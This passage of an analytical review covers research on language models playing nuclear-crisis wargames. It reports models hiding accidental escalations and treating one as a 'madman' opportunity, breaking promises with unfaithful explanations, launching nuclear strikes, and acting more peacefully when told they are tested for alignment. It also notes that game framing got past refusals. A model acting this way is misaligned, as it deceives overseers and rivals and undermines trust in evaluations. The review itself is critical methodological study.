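By any of these counts, most threats failed to make the rival back off. This is a weaker finding than the paper's claim that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, because the 73 percent of conditional threats that failed include those after which the rival stayed at the same level. Payne doesn't say how many rivals escalated further.

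The counts also lack a baseline for how often players de-escalate in general. If players lower their level of violence on 25 percent of all turns, whatever the other side has just done, then a 25 percent de-escalation rate after nuclear moves would mean that those moves had no effect. If the usual rate were 10 percent, the same figure would mean that they worked fairly often. The counts also omit the most successful nuclear strikes, those that win the game outright, because there is no next turn to measure.

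The few successes mostly came from players that had already shown they would act. Their threats became believable through earlier escalation, so the result offers little encouragement that a channel for threats will keep the peace.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents affected 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. The program told the player that its move had been accidental and prompted it to consider telling its rival, but no model ever did. Several discussed how to use the accident. GPT-5.2 described one as opening a "madman" window, in which its rival might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude raised the concern that one of its own accidents had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

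Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. But the rivals' inference may have been reasonable. If a player deliberately exceeds its signals on 20 percent of its nuclear-level turns and has accidents on another 10 percent, a rival that assumes every unannounced escalation is deliberate will be right two times out of three.

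The other player also had reason to stay silent. An accidental escalation tends to gain territory, and a player that had attacked on purpose could also call it a mistake. A confession is therefore not credible without something to back it up, such as an immediate withdrawal or an inspection. Messages helped players recover from mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma run by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, but those players gained from restoring cooperation. In Payne's game, each side gains the territory the other loses, so players have little reason to apologise.

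The accident rule also accounts for two of the three times a player reached full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one case and the campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the program raised both to 1,000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses its title to show that a literally accurate headline about these games can mislead, and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the rule.

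The rule makes the highest rungs dangerous even if a model never chooses full nuclear war. Any accident at 950 leads to full nuclear war, and so does an accident of two or more rungs at 850. Claude reached 850 ten times and never went to 1,000. If accidents happen 10 percent of the time and jumps of one, two and three rungs are equally likely, a player that chooses 850 ten times has about an even chance of starting a full nuclear war by accident. Claude therefore avoided one partly by luck, as well as by never choosing the top rung.

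### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline other than the 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory would win. In all but one of them, a player gained enough territory to win outright, and they lasted 11 turns on average. The table compares the two groups. The average action is measured on the ladder, and the wins exclude games that a model played against itself.

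| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior far more than the other models'. Its median peak level in a game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between two threats to destroy cities). It reached 450 or higher on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. Claude's median peak stayed around 850.

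Differences between the scenarios may explain part of this change. The games without a deadline were about alliance leadership and shifts in power. The games with a deadline were about a winner-takes-all contest for minerals, an expected nuclear attack, the survival of the regime and a military standoff. The prompt for the expected attack includes the words "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the one for regime survival includes a statement that all options must be considered. A model that used nuclear weapons in these games may have been responding to the stakes or following a strong hint in the prompt. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, but he thinks time pressure is the more likely cause because the models behaved fairly consistently across scenarios.

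The timing of some attacks supports him. On turn 15, the last of the contest for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. The prompt had described the high stakes since the first turn, so they don't explain why it waited until the last one. Six of the twelve games with a deadline ended within two turns of it. Chupilkin changed only whether players knew when the game would end, and his players also fought more when they knew.

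A direct test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Payne mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that come close to this. In those rounds, GPT-5.2 de-escalated when the deadline was not enforced, despite being told in the prompt that survival depended on striking first. Payne gives no figures for them.

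## Simulations that change the goal, the list of moves or the instructions

The deadlines in Payne's games changed what a player had to do to win, but not what it could say or promise to its rival, so a deadline is not an institution. Neither is a goal in the prompt or an instruction about how to reason. All three may still affect escalation more than institutions do.

Rivera and colleagues tested the same game without messages and, separately, without the nations' goals. Neither change had a significant effect on the average escalation score. Without goals, however, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took almost none even with goals, so their numbers could not fall much.

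That is weak evidence that goals matter more than messages. Rivera and colleagues tested seven prompt changes on each of three models, for a total of 21 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold, about one of them would look significant by chance.

### An order to settle the dispute

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw a much larger change. In their wargame, AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations whose old border dispute had become a military crisis. At first the players set their own agendas and avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third setting, League and Dawson ordered Red to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the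 crisis turned nuclear.

Fearon's bargaining model suggests why such an order could matter so much. In the earlier example, state A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and prefers any share of the prize above 0.50 to fighting. Suppose A is now instructed to count only the whole prize as success. War gives A a 60 percent chance of success and a compromise gives it none, so the bargaining range disappears. A might still learn through a message channel that B is willing to give up everything, but a mediator would have no compromise to propose. Red's order may have been less extreme, since League and Dawson do not report its terms.

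League and Dawson ran each setting only a few times, too few to establish the cause or to separate the effect of unstated goals from that of free-form moves. Free-form moves could help explain why the first two settings were calmer than Payne's games. They are less likely to explain the change in the third setting, where the new order is the only change League and Dawson describe.

### Training text or game design

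Panda and Reddie look for the cause in the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a war after limited nuclear use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Officials express more doubt in private, but those discussions seldom end up in training data.

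Panda and Reddie offer this explanation as plausible but uncertain. An observation by League and Dawson supports it. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, their AI players had France invade Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models were apparently repeating history instead of responding to their situation.

The two explanations make different predictions.

| Change to the experiment | If training text is the main cause | If the goal is the main cause |
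|---|---|---|
| Remove the order to win | Escalation stays high | Escalation falls |
| Keep the order, but train the model on more writing about de-escalation | Escalation falls | Escalation stays high |
| Keep the order, but have the model reason in another language | Escalation may change | Escalation stays about the same |

Rian Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* provides evidence on the last prediction. The model advises Alpha, the only nuclear-armed side in a contest over a resource. Alpha's leaders expect it "to WIN" by controlling more of the resource than its rival. In the final round, a nuclear launch guarantees victory and the rival cannot retaliate. Touchent varied the language and whether Alpha was behind (10 percent of the resource to 55), tied (30 to 30) or ahead (55 to 10). The table shows how often four of the nine models launched, as a percentage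 of 30 runs.

| Model | Behind, English | Behind, Japanese | Tied, English | Tied, Japanese | Ahead, English | Ahead, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 90 | 93 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

Claude Opus's behavior in English fits the goal explanation well, because it launched only when Alpha would otherwise have lost. Claude Sonnet's behavior fits the training-text explanation better. When the sides were tied, its launch rate fell from 93 percent in English to 17 percent in Japanese, although the goal and the moves were the same. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when Alpha was far ahead and could win without launching. Four other models also launched in most runs in every scenario and language.

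The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt and Alpha ahead, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37 percent when instructed to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But safety training may also work differently in different languages, so the gap is only indirect evidence about the training text. The models that did not launch were only relatively restrained, since in the published examples they chose full-scale conventional war.

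League and Dawson propose testing game design directly by running one fixed version of a model in one scenario, while varying both whether players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu of moves. They estimate that this would take a few hundred games. With 300 games, half of them with an assigned goal, a difference of more than about 11 percentage points in the rate of nuclear use would be statistically significant.

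That experiment would show how much the goal and the list of moves matter, but testing Panda and Reddie's explanation requires changing the model's training as well. Researchers could take an open model, train one copy further on writing about restraint and ending wars, and another on the same amount of unrelated text. Both copies would then play with and without the order to win. Both explanations could be right, since a model may learn from its training text what an order to win is supposed to involve.

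### Menus and time limits

Listing peaceful moves does not ensure that models use them. In Payne's games, models never used eight of the concessions available to them. A menu can also leave out a move that a model would have preferred. The "None of the above" check by Jensen and colleagues gives some idea of how often this happens. Models rejected every listed option in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 28 of 72 responses on other nuclear questions.

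Two experts then compared each of the 40 alternatives with what the same model had usually chosen from the original list. At least one expert matched 28 of the alternatives to that usual choice, often with a condition attached. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The original list therefore probably did not make the models seem much less peaceful than they were.

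With free-form moves, someone has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a language model used as referee can add escalation of its own. If a player orders a naval patrol and the referee decides that it collides with an enemy ship, the game becomes more dangerous even though the player did not choose to escalate. A comparison between menus and free-form moves therefore needs the same referee, or a fixed rule for outcomes, in both versions.

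Time limits increased fighting in Chupilkin's game and probably in Payne's, but they can also help negotiators reach agreement. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compared three ways of telling negotiating models about a deadline. Models closed the fewest deals when they were told the time limit only at the start, more when every turn showed the seconds remaining, and the most when every turn included a reminder to act with urgency.

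What happens when time runs out may explain the difference. A negotiator who has no deal by the deadline loses the chance to make one, so time pressure favours agreement. In Payne's games no settlement was possible, so a losing player had a reason to attack before the deadline.

### Instructions to de-escalate

Users can also try to reduce a model's escalation directly. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by repeating part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. They kept the eight nations, 14 days and 27 moves, but used only the neutral start and one small open model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times.

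They changed several settings, including temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. They also tried a roughly 50-word summary of research on escalation and two instructions for the private reasoning that each nation writes before it acts. The planning version called for a strategy that balanced the nation's objectives against the risk of provoking others, while the de-escalation version called for ways to de-escalate and reduce risk.

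| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Research summary | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Planning instruction | 4.61 | 28% |
| De-escalation instruction | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter report that lowering the temperature and adding the de-escalation instruction each reduced escalation by a statistically significant amount. The instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation per run in the baseline, or about six in total across the ten runs. The crises still worsened over time. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it.

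These are large effects for such small changes, but the effect of temperature may not carry over to other models. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of choosing a peaceful move and a 10 percent chance of attacking. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the chance of an attack falls to about 1 percent. If the model starts with a 60 percent chance of attacking, the same change raises it to 69 percent. Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to choose the move it already favors, so it would probably do nothing to restrain GPT-5.2 in Touchent's scenarios.

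The de-escalation instruction shows the model what kind of answer the user wants, so the result partly reflects the model following instructions. Asking for more reasoning can increase escalation. In Touchent's experiment, telling Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent when Alpha was ahead.

Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the models in Rivera and colleagues' original study. But Mistral's baseline score was lower than GPT-4's 9.8 and GPT-3.5's 20.9 in that study's neutral runs, so the test may have been easier than they intended. Their simulation also does not measure whether nations achieved their objectives, as they acknowledge, so a nation could get an excellent score even if it gave away everything its government wanted to protect.

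### What a rival can rely on

Elbaum and Panter gave each instruction to all eight nations. In a real crisis, a government controls only its own model, and its rival cannot see that model's prompt or know whether it will change.

This matters because a player's best move often depends on what it expects the other side to do. With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose A thinks that chance is 40 percent. If B's government secretly tells its model to de-escalate, the true chance may rise to 90 percent, but A doesn't know this and still attacks.

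B's government could publish the instruction, but a government planning a surprise attack could publish the same text. The announcement is not credible unless A can check which prompt B is using and B cannot change it unnoticed. A's model might infer B's restraint from B's conduct if the crisis lasts long enough and the record is visible.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by attacking a rival that is sure to hold back, so even proof that the rival will hold back would not give the player a reason to do the same. The delegated mediators in *CoopEval* avoid this problem because they hold back only if both players delegate to them. A prompt could contain the same condition, but it would become an institution only if the rival could verify it and rely on it to stay in force.

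An experiment could measure how much this matters by giving the de-escalation instruction to only one of two rivals. In some games the other player would not know about the instruction, and in others the program would truthfully reveal it and guarantee that it could not change. Comparing the uninstructed player's attack rate in the two versions would show whether knowing about a rival's restraint makes a model less or more likely to attack.

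## How far the results can be trusted and carried over

Telling a model that it is being tested for alignment can make it less willing to start a war, even without an instruction to de-escalate. Chupilkin gave 20 recent models 32 versions of a vignette about starting a war. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times per version with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" in front of the vignette and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 ratings. The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for all 20 models.

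Every experiment on models is a test, so this result casts doubt on whether the findings hold for language models outside experiments. Whether the findings are also evidence about people or states is a separate question.

### Awareness of a test

The sentence also changed which facts influenced the models. The table shows the size of each feature's effect in standard deviations, ignoring its direction.

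| Feature | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian deaths | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military deaths | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Chupilkin rescaled each model's ratings before this comparison, so the changes do not just reflect a narrower range of answers. The influence of domestic support fell by half. The influence of civilian deaths rose slightly, which could be due to chance. But because success now mattered less, civilian deaths became the most influential feature in 12 models, up from three.

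The sentence is unusually blunt, so a model given only hints of an experiment may react less strongly. The phrase "human values" may also work as an instruction to act on those values. Chupilkin acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of "tested" from that of the other words, and he does not treat the result as evidence of deception.

Even a weaker reaction to apparent tests could look like the effect of an institution. Suppose a model attacks in 10 percent of the games it treats as tests and 50 percent of the rest. In the baseline, it treats one game in five as a test, so it attacks in 42 percent of games overall. If adding a mediator to the prompt makes the game look more like a test of cooperation, and the model now treats three games in five as tests, the attack rate falls to 26 percent. The mediator would appear to have prevented more than a third of the attacks, although the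 whole drop came from the model treating more games as tests.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also hide a real effect. If a mediator halves the attack rate from 50 to 25 percent, researchers need about 60 games of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If the model attacks less because it treats every game as a test, and the mediator halves the rate from 10 to 5 percent, they need about 430 games of each version for the same chance. If the rate is already near zero, they could fail to detect any reduction. Chupilkin's sentence lowered the average rating of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 26.8 to 0.06, which left almost no room for anything else to lower it.

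Calling the decision a game can make models answer a question they would otherwise refuse. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. All nine answered when he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. His launch rates therefore describe what models do in a game, and some of those models would have refused to give the same advice outside one.

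### Wording and setting

A briefing that includes an instruction to avoid escalation can also include instructions that make a model escalate more. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), models simulated teams of American security advisers during a standoff with China in the Taiwan Strait. In some runs, the briefing listed the president's priorities in order: protect the lives of US service members, limit damage to an aircraft carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it became less likely to choose either of two options for holding fire.

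An institution's effect may depend just as much on the rest of the prompt. A mediator might restrain a model told to avoid war but not one told to put protecting its own troops first.

The results also depend on which country the model advises, as Jensen and colleagues found, and on which model is used. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. An institution that restrains one model in one setting may have no effect on another model, or in another setting, if there is no escalation to restrain.

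### Reasons that models give

A model's written explanation may not show why it escalated. About half of the explanations that Shi and colleagues collected for broken promises did not mention the promise.

Explanations are also easy to misclassify. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), six models chose actions from menus in four simulated international and domestic crises and explained each choice. GPT-4o then sorted the explanations by their main argument. The most common category for every model was "strategic stability and de-escalation", which covered 34 to 38 percent of its explanations. Yet the actions became more severe from one round to the next, which makes it look as if the models talked about peace while escalating.

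The definitions undermine that reading. The category also covers deterrence, signals to adversaries and the balance of power, so an explanation that argues for a threat could belong to it. The severity scale does not measure hostility either. The instructors who designed the American menu for a crisis over Taiwan rated both a military operation against China and the lifting of all tariffs on Chinese goods "High".

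A better way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it refers to. If a model writes that it attacked because it feared a surprise attack, researchers can rerun the game with a rival that has no forces near the border. If the model attacks just as often, fear of a surprise attack probably wasn't the cause.

### Models that nobody uses any more

Payne published the results of his nuclear tournament in February 2026. None of his three models was among the 20 that Chupilkin tested later that year, although eight came from the same three companies. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, so Chupilkin recorded the time, provider and exact model identifier for every answer.

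Newer models differ from older ones in more than capability. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o cooperated more than the newer models in games without an added institution, so a result about GPT-4o would have been a poor guide to its successors.

Some findings should hold up better than others as models change. Delegating to a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma is never worse than defecting, so a more capable model that maximises its own points should still delegate, and make fewer mistakes. The steadying effect of messages in the study by Lorè and colleagues is less secure, because it depended largely on two small models' habit of alternating between actions, which could disappear in the next version of those models.

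### How closely models resemble people

In an early comparison between models and experts, Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence or academia, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the president on how to respond to a large group of Chinese militia boats near an American carrier group, including when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, including their discussions, in 80 games.

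GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the gap has to reach about 18 percentage points to be significant for an action that half the teams choose, so the comparison could have missed sizeable differences on some of these actions.

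Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions. The players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when the prompt described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Real advisers argue, and who takes part can affect the result. Simulated teams may therefore make an institution's effect look more uniform than it would be among people.

We can better judge whether an institution would affect people as it affects models by comparing how the two react when something changes than by comparing which actions they choose. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. The human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded clearly only to China's stance, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training.

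This evidence is encouraging but weak. With about 24 human teams in each group, if half would otherwise choose an action, a feature would have to change that share by about 28 percentage points for the effect to be statistically significant. Training may have had a smaller effect than that on the experts' choices. Also, none of the three features was an institution.

Solopova and colleagues compared newer models with groups of students at American universities in four simulations. Three concerned the Middle East, the Arctic, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan, and the fourth concerned a wildfire in the United States. Each student group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

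| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' between 17 and 33 percent of the time. By round 2, the models' choices matched the students' about that often.

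Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex, but at least part of the fall in agreement between rounds has simpler explanations. The students heard and discussed the results of round 1 before they chose again. The prompt asked each model to choose for all the actors and both rounds in a single answer, so the models could not react to those results. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, also had only one round, so it raised agreement in round 1 but not in round 2. If Gemini had matched the students on every wildfire decision, it would have matched them on 36 percent of the other decisions in round 1, close to its 33 percent in round 2.

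Severity rose significantly for all six models, and the students' choices became more severe too. This could reflect a shared tendency to escalate, but a harsher menu in round 2 would also make anyone's choices more severe. Comparing the choices with random picks from each menu would help distinguish these explanations.

### Games without people

Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to call a game between models a wargame. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure. Much of its value comes from learning how and why the players reached their decisions, which the players discuss in a debriefing. Treating a wargame as a search for the best strategy misses this. The reasons that models write down can't replace evidence about how people think.

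Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, points to things a model lacks, such as personal grudges and the human tendency to forget. Forgetting is especially relevant to reputation, because in the experiments with models a program decides exactly which past moves each player sees, while a real leader may remember one humiliation for decades and forget several kept promises.

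Early attempts by the US military to replace human wargame players with computer models are also a warning. Play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons, according to 2021 research by Emery that Lamparth and colleagues cite.

The objection is convincing when applied to people. If a message channel reduces attacks between two copies of GPT-5 Mini, that is no reason to expect a hotline to do the same between two presidents. But Panda and Reddie accept that such games can teach researchers about the models themselves. Payne concedes that nobody is giving ChatGPT nuclear codes, but he still thinks it matters that the models can deceive and manage a reputation.

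Whether the results carry over matters more if governments use models in planning. Drinkall lists several American contracts, including Thunderforge, awarded in March 2025 to Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. It is meant to draft military plans and test them in automated wargames, under human oversight, at first for the US commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Models have also begun to appear in games with human players. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russian team in an Arctic crisis.

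But most of these uses involve models advising or training people, whereas the models in the experiments decide alone. A president can ignore a model's advice, and the president, not the model, incurs an audience cost for backing down. The models advising two governments may never exchange messages. An experiment closer to current practice would give each human player a model as an adviser and add the institution to the game between the humans.

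### When the referee is a model

When models act as both players and referee, their text determines both what a player attempts and what actually happens in the simulation. Matlin calls one of the resulting failures "escalation-through-adjudication".

A small difference in the referee's rulings can make collisions much more common even when the players behave the same way. Suppose the players order ten risky naval patrols in each game. If the referee gives each patrol a 1 percent chance of causing a collision, about 10 percent of games will include one. If the chance is 5 percent, about 40 percent will.

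This could distort a test of an institution. A referee that reads about a mediator in the game's history may describe the same patrol as uneventful, which would make it seem that the mediator had restrained the players. Human supervisors may not notice. According to an article in War on the Rocks, people often accept a model's ruling without question, but can debate a human referee's reasoning.

Matlin concludes that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence others can check, that the system is safe for that use. He thinks ordinary benchmarks can't provide this. For now, he would use open-ended wargames only to look for failures in models that influence decisions. An experiment on an institution can fit within that limit as long as nobody treats low escalation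 as proof that a model is safe to deploy.

### What a convincing experiment would need

To test an institution, researchers need a crisis in which models attack in some baseline games but not all, and in which the two sides can reach a settlement. The comparison version should include a useless institution with an equally long description, such as an official who only takes minutes. If attacks fall as much with the minute-taker as with a mediator, the mediation itself made no difference.

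Researchers should also run both versions with and without a sentence about testing. Chupilkin recommends comparing obvious tests with less obvious ones. If a mediator reduces attacks by a similar proportion with and without the sentence, the reduction is unlikely to come from the model's awareness that it is being tested.

Repeating one prompt hundreds of times can't show whether the result would hold with different wording. Suppose a mediator lowers the attack rate by 15 percentage points on average, but its effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. With a single wording, researchers could easily measure an effect of 5 or 25 points, however many games they ran. With 16 wordings, the standard error due to wording falls to 2.5 points. The same reasoning applies to scenarios and models. Publishing the prompts and code would let others repeat the experiment when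 new models appear.

The researchers should name their main measure before they start, since a study that tries many measures will find some differences by chance. They should count the players' choices separately from the referee's rulings, and use either fixed rules for outcomes or a referee that does not know which version it is judging. They should also record the terms of any settlement, because otherwise a mediator that keeps the peace by persuading one side to surrender would look as good as one that finds a compromise.

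A claim about people needs an experiment in which some groups of people play with the institution and others without it. Researchers would then compare the change among people with the change among models. Similar baseline attack rates would not be enough, because people and models can attack equally often without a mediator and still respond differently to one.
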